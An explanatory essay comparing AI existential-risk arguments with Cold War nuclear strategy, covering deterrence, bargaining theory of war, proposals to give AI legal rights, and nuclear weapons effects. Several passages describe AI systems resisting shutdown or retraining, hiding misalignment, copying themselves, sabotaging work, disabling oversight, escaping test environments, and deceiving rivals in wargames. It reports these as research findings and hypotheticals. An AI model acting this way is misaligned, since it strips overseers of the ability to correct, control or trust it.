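# Where the Comparison Between AI Existential Risk and Cold War Nuclear Strategy Fails

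## What is being compared when AI-risk thinkers are likened to Cold War defense intellectuals?

The defense intellectuals were civilian analysts who shaped United States nuclear strategy in the first decades of the Cold War. Many worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force. They advised on war between nuclear-armed sides, which nobody had fought. AI-risk thinkers are the researchers, executives and writers who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. Commentators now often liken them to the defense intellectuals, with advanced AI in place of the bomb. People who accept the comparison tend to borrow nuclear remedies for AI, such as deterrence and arms control, so it matters how far the comparison holds.

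### Advice about a war nobody had fought

Bernard Brodie was a 35-year-old naval theorist at Yale when the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945. Within days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*, he had put sea power aside and started a book about the bomb, published in 1946 as *The Absolute Weapon*. Its best-known passage is about the military, which until then had prepared to win wars: "From now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." In extracts posted on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012), Brodie reasons that the bomb encourages aggression if an aggressor can use it without fear of substantial retaliation in kind, so a country must first guarantee that it could retaliate. This is deterrence, which means preventing an act by threatening a response that the other side believes will come and wants to avoid. Brodie did not expect it to end the political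 crises that lead to wars.

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter argued that only the ability to strike second deters, meaning the ability to retaliate with forces that have survived an enemy's attempt to disarm you. Most Western commentators at the time assumed that deterrence was guaranteed because both superpowers had bombs and the means to deliver them, but the size of an arsenal is a poor measure of the ability to strike second. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers sat at ten separate points in very strong shelters, the chance of one surviving the attack would be around one in a million.

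Surviving an attack was only one of his hurdles. A retaliatory force also had to operate in peacetime at an affordable cost, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get through the air defenses, and destroy targets that civil defense might have protected. Each hurdle lowered the chance of success. A hypothetical weapon with an independent 80% chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles, including survival, would clear them all about a third of the time.

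When both sides have a secure second strike, each can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. This condition is called mutual assured destruction (MAD), and under it neither side gains by starting a war. In game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, mutual restraint is then an equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no party gains by departing alone. Strategists use the term strategic stability when neither side gains by striking first even in a crisis.

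The economist Thomas Schelling studied how a crisis might undo this. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), he tried to build an explicit model in which each side's fear increases with its estimate of the other's fear, so that a small initial probability of attack grows even though both players are rational and understand their predicament. Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, was more interested in what would happen if deterrence failed. *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (1960) covers genetic damage, medical problems and long-term recovery after a thermonuclear war, and the acts a country might hope to deter, from a direct attack to lesser provocations. His readiness to discuss recovery made him one of the models for the title character of the film *Dr. Strangelove*.

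All of this was deduction, with very little evidence to check it against. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, remarked that novelists had been more explicit than analysts about how a war might start. RAND's own attempts at scenarios were games. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history based on RAND's archives, describes two versions of a "Cold War Game" that rival divisions built in the mid-1950s. The mathematicians' version was heavily simplified, and its players used nuclear weapons several times. In one run, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, representing the Middle East, then occupied them both. The social scientists' version was much more realistic, and nobody in it used a nuclear weapon. People who had called for bold policies in print became cautious once they had to play a government.

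The history attributes the difference to the emotional weight of realistic play. A few games under different rules cannot establish that, but they do show how much the answer depended on how an analyst set up the question. Carol Cohn, who observed defense intellectuals closely in the 1980s, objected similarly to their talk of "limited nuclear war". No such war had ever happened, and the concept assumed calm leaders who knew exactly which weapons the enemy had used and on what targets.

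### What the AI-risk thinkers argue

Several of the world's most powerful companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The people most worried about it say it poses an existential risk, meaning it could cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future.

Their central argument starts from the way developers build AI systems, which is by training them on data instead of writing out their behavior line by line. Nobody has a reliable way to ensure that a trained system ends up with the goals its makers had in mind. Misaligned AI pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Engineers can find and correct this fault in a weak system, but a superintelligent system might foresee the correction and prevent it. Almost any goal would also give such a system a use for the energy, land and computers that people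 depend on.

The historian Matthew Lowenstein uses horses to make a version of the argument, which Niall Ferguson (2026) takes up in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. American farms had roughly 20 million horses in the 1910s and 1.6 million in 1974. The decline required no ill will toward horses, because engines had made them unnecessary. Lowenstein argues that a less intelligent party does well only while the more intelligent one finds it useful or happens to care about it. The example shows how dependence can end badly, but it gives no reason to expect an AI to have aims of its own, which is the part of the argument critics most often doubt.

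In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear not only loss of control but also rival states that use AI to seek dominance, and terrorists who use it to make biological weapons or attack power grids. The nuclear precedent fits these last two dangers more easily than loss of control because they arise from people's deliberate actions.

The two groups are also similar in temperament. Daniel Ellsberg, who joined RAND in the late 1950s, recalled that he and another analyst in his twenties didn't join its generous pension plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect it. Some people who work on AI risk have given the same reason for not saving.

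### Who draws the comparison, and for what purpose

The most widely quoted link between AI and nuclear war is a one-sentence statement from May 2023. It calls for mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A preamble, which DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said the aim was to make such worries easier to voice. The statement ranks AI risk among the world's priorities but does not address how a catastrophe would unfold or what strategy would prevent it. The press release's headline went further, putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

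Some security scholars objected even to the ranking. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, warns that the image of sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race dangerous. It proposes nuclear winter as a better model because the harm spreads through global systems in uncertain and complicated ways.

Hendrycks and his co-authors use the comparison to develop a strategy. They reject electricity, software and the printing press as analogies for AI because they leave out the danger to national security. Instead, they invoke Kahn's phrase "thinking about the unthinkable" and treat AI chips as the counterpart of uranium. They also adapt MAD into Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would deter each other's bids for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage them.

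In a June 2026 paper, Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, says the world "desperately" needs someone of Henry Kissinger's breadth to write the AI equivalent of *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957). The paper opens with that book, which identified a central weakness in American strategy: a threat to start an all-out nuclear war was hard to believe because it carried so much risk for the United States. Ferguson also sketches part of the book he wants written. He compares the American lead in AI to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb, though he calls the analogy "admittedly imperfect". He thinks China, fearing what the United States might do with its lead, could move first, most likely against Taiwan, where nearly all of the most advanced chips are made. He proposes détente, built on an arms control agreement that covers AI.

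Ferguson's own account of the Cold War makes that remedy harder to believe in. He notes that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on strategic weapons until it had caught up, yet he expects China to want talks precisely because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. That may be right, but it is a judgment about China's interests, and the Soviet precedent is evidence against it.

Others use the comparison to criticize how AI is handled today. The journalist Robert Wright (2026), in *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one*, complains that atomic-age thinkers worked creatively on how rivals could both lose, and so on why they should cooperate, while today's foreign policy establishment mostly talks about staying ahead of China. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points to the first risk-analysis frameworks, which US nuclear researchers devised during the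 Cold War, and argues that AI in defense systems should meet established risk thresholds too.

Nathan Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, admires the defense intellectuals much less. Matias, who studies technology policy, had been reading the historian Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name, about scientists who advised the government and campaigned for arms control in public while working for weapons makers in private. He suspects that insiders can now adjust the meanings of "safety" and "alignment" to suit their interests, as Cold War insiders could with "stability". He also wonders whether the well-funded people who warn of an AI apocalypse are trying to build something like the military-industrial complex. This is a conjecture about motives, and he admits that his own case for independent testing of AI is also a request for money. If he is right, officials have a reason to check who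 pays the experts, but that would not settle whether superintelligence is dangerous.

### When a difference matters

Critics of the nuclear analogy usually answer it with a list. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) list ten similarities and ten differences and judge that the differences outweigh the similarities. For example, a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade, while an AI system that helps a chemist find a drug could also help a terrorist find a nerve agent. This is a good example, but counting cannot decide the question when there are ten items on each side, and Klyman and Piliero do not say how to weigh one item against another.

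In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, examines how scholars use the analogy. She searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language works on AI risk or governance that explicitly draw on the nuclear domain, and followed up their reference lists. She excluded works that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory or made no recommendation about AI. She sorted the remaining 43 into four areas: the early governance of transformative technologies, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

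The differences these scholars report include AI's existence as software, its speed of development, the leading role of private companies, the difficulty of verifying any agreement, and the lack of a shared view of the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz accepts them. She argues that the analogy is useful all the same, because three of its functions do not require the two cases to be closely alike:

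- It supplies concepts. One group of researchers combined the logic of arms races with that of patent races and found that spending on safety can raise the overall risk, if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.
- It supplies warnings. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw in it a device to preserve the American lead. A plan for AI that locks in one country's advantage can expect a similar reception.
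- It widens the range of policies that people will consider. Serious statesmen once discussed handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body, which makes equally drastic ideas for AI easier to raise.

Her selection rules favor this result somewhat, since authors who found nothing to learn from nuclear history were less likely to qualify. The defense is still a fair answer to anyone who calls the analogy useless, but it does not show that any particular conclusion of nuclear strategy is true of AI. Borrowed concepts also bring assumptions; for example, anyone who talks of deterring something assumes that it can understand a threat and prefers to avoid the harm.

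Under a stricter test, a conclusion about nuclear weapons carries over to AI only if the feature it depended on is present in both cases. One of the works in Hatz's review, by the philosopher Toby Ord, concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that AI developers should not put off safety research in the hope that secrecy will preserve their lead. That conclusion depends on ideas leaking to rivals. AI research can leak too, so the difference between software and bombs does not undermine it. But as Wright points out, nuclear deterrence relied on knowing where the missiles had come from, and cyberattacks are generally hard to trace. The conclusion that the threat of retaliation deters attack therefore does not carry over to AI-driven cyberattacks unless defenders find a way to identify the attacker.

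The nuclear half of the test needs the same care, because a feature may have existed in RAND's models but not in reality, as Cohn argued about limited war and Wohlstetter about the supposedly automatic balance.

Nuclear strategy, as its practitioners usually presented it, relied mainly on five premises. First, the adversary was a separate group of people who could understand a threat and weigh it. Second, physicists could calculate the weapon's effects. Third, experience or experiment could test at least some of the strategists' claims. Fourth, states controlled the weapons. Fifth, the two sides could reach a stable balance in which neither gained by striking first. All five premises are open to doubt for advanced AI, as several are for the Cold War itself.

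## What changes if the technology itself may be the adversary?

Nuclear strategists planned against other people, while people who fear misaligned AI also have to plan against the machine. A warhead could explode by accident, but it had no aims of its own, and strategists directed their threats at the government that owned it. Even the doomsday machine, one of the great fears of the Cold War, had no will. An article for West Point's Modern War Institute says that nuclear security ultimately means controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties, while AI safety also means controlling an intelligent system that might outwit its makers.

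Whether deterrence can survive this change depends on what a threat requires of the party that receives it.

### What a threat requires of its target

Schelling separates brute force from coercion in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). Brute force takes or holds something regardless of what the enemy wants, and it works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. Coercion works by influencing the enemy's choice, so it needs an enemy who can choose. In Schelling's example, two drivers both want to go first through an intersection. A tank can force its way through, but anyone else has to threaten a collision and hope that the other driver sees them, values his car or his limbs, and controls his vehicle. Schelling therefore writes that "the threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle."

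Deterrence is a form of coercion. Schelling did not set out its requirements as a checklist, but his discussion contains four:

- The adversary has something to lose, and the side making the threat knows what it is.
- The adversary understands which of its actions would bring the harm.
- The adversary believes the threat.
- The adversary expects to escape the harm if it complies.

The Soviet leadership met these conditions fairly well. It had cities, an army and a wish to survive, and it could read American statements. Assurance was the weakest point, because a government that feared a surprise attack might doubt that holding back would keep it safe.

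An AI without feelings could still have something to lose. If it pursues a goal over time, it can lose its computing power, its continued operation, or the goal itself, which engineers can train away. Finding out what the goal is would be harder. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes an AI that researchers trained in a simple game to collect apples and avoid monsters. The AI also learned to pick up shields for protection, and it kept collecting them when the researchers put it in a world without monsters, where they were useless. It had come to treat shields as a goal in themselves, which its designers had not intended, so a threat to its apples alone would have missed part of what it had to lose.

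An AI can also run as many identical copies of itself at once, whereas a government has one capital and one population. If the copies share a goal, destroying one does little to set back that goal.

Understanding is probably the easiest condition to meet. Today's language models can understand a threat stated in plain words, and in a 2024 study that Salib and Goldstein cite, GPT-4 matched or beat people on most tests of working out what others believe. The same ability makes a misaligned system more dangerous, because a system that can foresee its own shutdown can take steps to prevent it.

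An AI might not believe the threats made against it. Schelling points out in *The Art of Commitment* that a threat can work even if carrying it out would badly hurt the side that makes it, so long as the other side believes it. The threats available against an AI would hurt people too. If it had spread copies of itself across the internet, a government might have to threaten to shut down much of the network. Soviet leaders had to judge American resolve from speeches and troop movements, but an AI with access to its makers' messages might know better than Soviet leaders did whether its opponents would carry out a threat. Planners also could not easily test how an AI would respond, since a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently.

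Assurance, a credible promise to spare a party that complies, is the hardest condition to meet. Schelling wrote of a victim who faces destruction whatever he does: "The prospect of certain death may stun him, but it gives him no choice." Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think a misaligned AI would be in this position under present law, which treats it as its owner's property. If its goals overlap with the owner's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the owner does better to delete or retrain it, however well it behaves. Threatening further penalties then would not deter it, just as the penalty for murder would not deter a thief who will already hang for stealing from killing a witness.

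This reasoning assumes that the owner knows about the misalignment. A system that nobody suspects still has much to lose by misbehaving, so the risk of exposure might restrain it. But that restraint would last only until nobody could stop the system, and in the meantime the system would have an incentive to hide its misalignment.

If coercion fails, people can still use force against an AI system. Engineers can cut it off from the internet, restrict what it can access, or turn off its power, whatever the system wants or believes. But force works only if people are stronger than the system, so Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems by power. People can reliably control a low-power system, so they don't need to deter it. A high-power system could reliably overwhelm people, so their threats wouldn't deter it. Deterrence could matter only for moderate-power systems, which have some chance of escaping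 control but would run a real risk of losing a fight. Salib and Goldstein expect this range to be wide.

### Relying on the kind of system one is planning against

RAND's analysts used computers, and Cold War governments relied on radar to warn of attack. Those machines made mistakes, but they had no stake in the outcome. Planners who face a misaligned AI may use similar AI systems to estimate its strength, search its code for hidden aims and advise on whether to shut it down. If those systems share its faults, they could all err in the same direction.

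Militaries are already bringing AI into such work. American nuclear command and control has more than 250 systems, according to the Modern War Institute article. In March 2025 the head of US Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton, told senators that AI would help officers follow events and speed up human decisions. Many governments promise to keep a human "in the loop", but Herbert Lin of Stanford points out that the phrase may not cover the assessment of early warnings or recommendations about targets. A person could then make the final decision on evidence that an AI had selected.

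The article also warns that states in conflict will try to deceive each other's AI with false sensor readings and corrupted data. These attacks could weaken the safeguards that keep the AI aligned, so a state trying to mislead its enemy's AI might free it from human control. The article suggests that nuclear powers might agree to leave one another's most sensitive AI systems alone.

Relying on AI is risky even if it is not misaligned. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI short of superintelligence may miss things people grasp intuitively, reproduce the biases in its training data, and be vulnerable to clever manipulation.

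*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides some evidence of how current models handle threats. In its simulation, three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both players moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one and notified only that player.

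The models answered threats with counter-escalation more often than compliance. When both sides found each other's threats credible, the conflict sped up instead of stopping. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare, but the taboo against using nuclear weapons did not hold the models back. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate its rival or withdraw. They also tried to deceive one another, signaling peaceful intentions while preparing to attack.

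The results depended heavily on the setup. Claude won all of its open-ended games but only a third of those with a deadline, while GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and three-quarters of those with a deadline. Results had also varied with the design in RAND's two versions of the Cold War Game. Payne's models were playing human leaders in a fictional crisis, with nothing at stake for themselves, so the study provides little evidence about whether an AI would give way to a threat against its own operation. The study is more relevant to the use of AI as an adviser, where its results are consistent with an earlier comparison that Payne cites. In that comparison, Lamparth and colleagues found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

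### Why two sides may fight when both would lose by it

Even if an AI meets Schelling's conditions, the two sides might not come to terms, though a war would damage both. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational sides fight when both should prefer a settlement that reflects their chances in a war but avoids the destruction.

If two sides have equal chances of winning a war that would destroy 20% of what they are fighting over, each can expect 40% from fighting. Both would do better with any division that gives each side more than 40%. A good explanation of war therefore has to show what stops them from agreeing on such a division, not just that one side thought it would gain by fighting.

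Fearon finds two convincing answers. First, leaders have private information about their strength and resolve, and they have reasons to misrepresent it to get a better deal. Second, the two sides can see a deal that both would prefer, but at least one of them would later have an incentive to break it, which he calls a commitment problem. He also considers disputes over indivisible things, such as which prince takes a throne, but he thinks side payments can usually settle them.

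In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein applies this account to conflict between people and AI systems of roughly human-level power. He expects both obstacles to be unusually severe.

Leaders would have poor information about their chance of winning a war against an AI, because AI capabilities are hard to measure. A score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of victory. No such war has happened, nobody can read a model's plans from its inner workings, and weapons that kill people may do nothing to software. Some leaders may also refuse to believe that a machine could fight at all, and so put their chance of victory at 100%.

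Two sides can reach a deal if they are uncertain in the same way, but disagreement about their chances of winning can prevent one. If each side in the example thought it had a 70% chance of winning, each would expect war to give it 56% of the total, and no division can give both sides that much. States misjudge one another too, and Goldstein cites the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs as an example. But states usually have past wars to learn from and can count each other's planes and missiles.

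The commitment problem arises because AI is likely to grow stronger. It can lead to war even when both sides know the odds. Suppose that people and an AI are dividing something worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes everything in both periods. Each side also suffers a one-time loss of 0.1 from fighting. People would win a fight in the first period with probability 0.9, but in the second with probability only 0.2.

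Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7 to people. Under peace, they can get at most the whole stake, worth 1, in the first period. In the second period the AI could expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting, so it would accept no less, leaving people at most 0.3. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.3 to people, and they do better to attack at once.

Fighting now gives the AI an expected 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Both sides would do better if the AI could bind itself to take only 0.2 over the two periods, leaving 1.8 for people. But in the second period, an AI that can get 0.7 by fighting has no reason to settle for 0.2, and people know this in advance. This is why Fearon blames preventive war on the inability to make binding promises, rather than on the growth of one side's power itself.

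The conclusion depends on the numbers. With the same costs, people would prefer peace if their chance of winning now were below 0.7, or if their chance of winning later were above 0.6. Real planners would not know either figure.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a large shift in power. Models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power, they sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and they may come to improve themselves. Sudden shifts are especially dangerous because gradual ones give the two sides time to adjust their bargain.

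Some of the obvious compromises would shift power between the two sides. An AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later dispute, and so would people who let the AI improve itself. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in preventive wars, in surprise attacks by a side that gains from striking first, and in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis.

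Americans debated preventive war in similar terms during their nuclear monopoly, from 1945 to 1949. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy the atomic plants of any country that was not a firm ally before that country became a threat. The United States did not attack, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. A temporary lead therefore does not make war inevitable.

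Unlike the United States in the Cold War, humanity is building its own potential adversary, one that would be stronger than it is. The United States could not have stopped Soviet physicists without a war, but people can decide not to train a more powerful AI system. Competition between companies and between states makes that decision hard, but it still requires far less sacrifice than a war.

Second, the Soviet bomb mainly made a later war more destructive, while a more capable AI might win one more easily. In the example, if a war in the second period did 0.6 of damage to the rising side instead of 0.1, that side could expect only 0.2 from fighting. The other side could then keep up to 0.8 in that period, and peace would be worth up to 1.8 to it, more than the 1.7 from attacking now. Nuclear retaliation would have done this kind of damage, but people have no obvious equivalent to use against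 an AI.

Goldstein also asks whether such a war could stay limited. Schelling argued that enemies who cannot negotiate often stop at lines they both notice, such as a river, a coast, or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. These focal points work best when they restrain both sides in the same way. Each government spares the other's cities partly to protect its own. An AI may have no cities or civilians to protect, and its data centers may stand inside human cities.

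His remedies would make the AI more like a state. He suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each human city with a cluster of computers to be destroyed in retaliation. Humans would then have something to threaten, as the old strategies require. But territory would also give a possibly hostile system a base, which is a serious risk to take to make it easier to deter.

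Goldstein's analysis in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War* leaves out AI that is vastly stronger than people. He accepts that bargaining models don't apply to humans who step on anthills, because the stronger side loses almost nothing in the conflict. A commenter on the forum version of the paper objected that an AI catastrophe might be more like a hurricane or an asteroid, with which nobody can negotiate. The objection does not affect Goldstein's argument about human-level systems, but it does mean that the argument cannot be extended to superintelligence, which many AI-risk thinkers fear most.

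### Legal rights as an alternative to threats

Salib and Goldstein propose changing the AI's incentives by giving it something to gain. They model the present situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. Attacking means trying to disable the other side permanently, which for people includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

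| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back too. Attacking is better for the AI in either case, and people face the same choice, so both attack. The numbers are illustrative, and the dilemma depends only on how they rank.

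Salib and Goldstein find that a right not to be deleted would be a fragile remedy. The right transfers value from people to the AI, so people will be tempted to withdraw it. It may also be impossible to set at a level that works. For example, if the AI must get more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000 to keep the peace, a transfer can satisfy both when there is 5,000 to share. If a successful attack were worth only 3,999, no transfer could.

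"AI Rights for Human Safety" recommends giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. An AI could then sell its work, for example by designing a vaccine in return for computing time. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, because a breach would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce thousands of small bargains that benefit both sides. In the paper's model, each side gains 3 from every exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more than the 5,000 it would get from a successful attack.

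These rights would help meet Schelling's conditions by giving the AI property to lose and a reason to expect that complying will leave it better off. Fines and other graduated penalties could then begin to deter it.

The calculation assumes that both sides value distant gains as much as immediate ones. If each exchange is worth even 0.06% less than the one before, the total never passes 5,000, however long trade continues. Salib and Goldstein therefore understate the problem when they say that dropping the assumption would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. The assumption is more plausible if trade is frequent, since little time would pass between exchanges. But an AI that expected people to shut it down soon would have good reason to prefer immediate gains.

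Even when trade is worth more than attack, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. The law would have to convince each side that the other intended to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein point to evidence that trade reduces violence among people. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less conflict between the two groups. But the parties in these cases had broadly similar abilities, and none could copy itself or double its strength within a year.

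The main weakness of the proposal is that an AI could trade while it was weak, use its earnings to grow stronger, and then attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this. They would deny AI systems any right to improve or copy themselves freely, or to keep their activities private, and would penalize attempts to gain power more severely than the immediate harm would justify. They also argue that people would remain useful trading partners for a long time, because even an AI that was better at every task might prefer to leave the less valuable tasks to people and spend its own time on the others. This stops being true if people cost more to sustain than their work is worth, for example because they need energy that the AI could use.

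They also suggest a kind of second strike, an automatic system that would cripple advanced chip production if an AI attacked. People could manage with older chips, but the AI might lose what it needed most. This would give the AI more to lose by fighting, as the threat of nuclear retaliation did for the superpowers. The system would fail if the AI had already stockpiled enough chips or could disable the system first, which is the problem Wohlstetter raised about whether bombers would survive a first strike.

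### The view that the danger lies with people

All of this assumes that an AI could become an adversary. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected that view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, rather than as a separate species. They argue that a system's power depends on what people allow it to do, and that people usually want to see it work reliably on minor tasks before they trust it with major ones. A system that pursued its instructions in absurd and harmful ways would probably fail long before anyone put it in charge of something important.

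On this view, the first premise of nuclear strategy still holds. The adversary is a government, a criminal or a careless company, which people can threaten, sue or defend against.

The evidence so far does not settle which view is right. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which versions of Claude and GPT-4, told that systems with different goals would replace them, introduced subtle errors into their work and tried to disable oversight and copy themselves to other servers. But at least some of these models were pursuing goals that the experimenters had given them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. These incidents show that developers can lose control of agents in practice, but an agent can break out while pursuing an assigned task, without any lasting aim of its own.

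Rendall and his co-authors take the possibility of an AI adversary much more seriously. They identify three dangers in a race to build superintelligence. A rival may overtake you, or the race may start a war, as in earlier arms races. The third danger, which they consider new, is that everyone may lose control of the technology. International politics has no government above the states, and a state with superintelligence might make itself one. Rendall and his colleagues warn that a system that escaped control might take that position itself, and the state that won the race would then lose out along with the others.

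This is a good reason not to treat AI policy purely as a contest between governments, even if the third danger is fairly unlikely. But it does not establish how likely that danger is. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on dangerous faults appearing while the stakes are still low. A system that understood its situation well enough to behave safely until it had more power would defeat that safeguard. Whether developers could recognize such a system depends on how well they understand what they have built.

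## Were nuclear weapons better understood than AI is?

Physicists could calculate a great deal about a nuclear bomb before anyone exploded one, whereas AI developers cannot do the same for the abilities or goals of a new model. This difference applies mainly to the bomb as a device. Strategists knew much less about other things they needed to know, such as what bombs would do to people and the environment and how a war fought with many of them would go. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War* (1975) described hydrogen bomb technology as well understood, but added that many important discoveries about the weapons' effects had come by accident.

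### The bomb as a device

A bomb's yield is the energy it releases, measured by the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. The blast spreads through a volume of air, and volume grows with the cube of distance, so a bomb needs about eight times the energy to produce the same pressure twice as far away. The radius of blast damage therefore grows with the cube root of yield, so multiplying the yield by a thousand multiplies the radius by ten.

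The MIT Press Reader's *The Devastating Effects of Nuclear Weapons* gives destruction radii for bombs that explode at the best altitude for blast. It counts everything as destroyed where the blast adds at least 5 pounds per square inch to normal air pressure.

| Yield | Radius of destruction | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kilotons | 2 miles | 13 square miles |
| 1 megaton | 4.4 miles | 61 square miles |
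| 10 megatons | 9.4 miles | 278 square miles |

By the cube-root rule, each tenfold increase in yield should multiply the radius by 2.15, and these figures come close. Planners could conclude from the rule that ten one-megaton bombs, spaced so that their circles do not overlap, destroy more than twice as much area as a single ten-megaton bomb.

Predicting the yield itself was harder. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The test, named Castle Bravo, released 15 megatons, roughly twice what the designers had predicted. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the forecast as 6 to 7 megatons, and the arms control agency gave it as about 8.

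The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction in the fuel. Natural lithium contains lithium-6 and lithium-7, and fast neutrons can turn lithium-7 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this explanation false. It was easy to believe because published estimates of how readily the reaction occurs rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But when Los Alamos scientists simulated the test with modern computer codes, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield, and a colleague at the Livermore weapons laboratory got similar results with different codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect other errors in the forecast, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, but they think the real cause may never be fully understood.

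Weapons scientists still cannot explain a 1954 test whose yield was 2.5 times the forecast. The error was manageable, though, because the designers could measure it as soon as the bomb went off and because it had a limited effect on blast damage. The radius of blast damage grows with the cube root of the yield, so it was only about 36% larger than forecast.

### Effects that planners missed or left out

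The rule did not cover fallout, the radioactive debris that a nuclear explosion throws into the air. About six hours after Castle Bravo, fine, sandy ash began to fall on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat about 90 miles downwind, and on Rongelap, an inhabited atoll about 100 miles downwind. Both were well outside the area that the United States had closed for the test. The fallout contaminated 7,000 square miles, nearly twenty times the area that the cube-root rule gives for blast damage from a bomb of that size.

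In July 1962, in a test named Starfish Prime, the United States exploded a bomb of about 1.4 megatons some 250 miles above the Pacific. The encyclopedia entry *Starfish Prime* puts the yield very close to the design value. Physicists had also predicted an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that drives currents through wires. Discover Magazine's *The 50th anniversary of Starfish Prime* reports that the pulse was far larger than they expected. It drove many of the instruments off scale and knocked out about 300 streetlights in Hawaii, some 900 miles away. Particles from the explosion became trapped in the Earth's magnetic field, and the American Physical Society reports that the test damaged at least a third of the 24 satellites then in orbit.

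The pulse mattered for strategy because it could disable equipment in the systems that control nuclear weapons. Wohlstetter had listed receiving the order to fire as one of the hurdles for a retaliatory force. If each bomber fails independently, a larger force makes it more likely that some get through. But a pulse could cut off many bombers from their orders at once, in which case extra bombers help much less.

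The failure to count fire damage was different, because everyone knew about fire. It had caused enormous damage at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, yet for half a century American war plans counted only blast damage. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study for Congress, explained that conservative planners rely on what they can predict. Fire damage depends on the weather and on how buildings are constructed, so they left it out and accepted that their figures would be too low.

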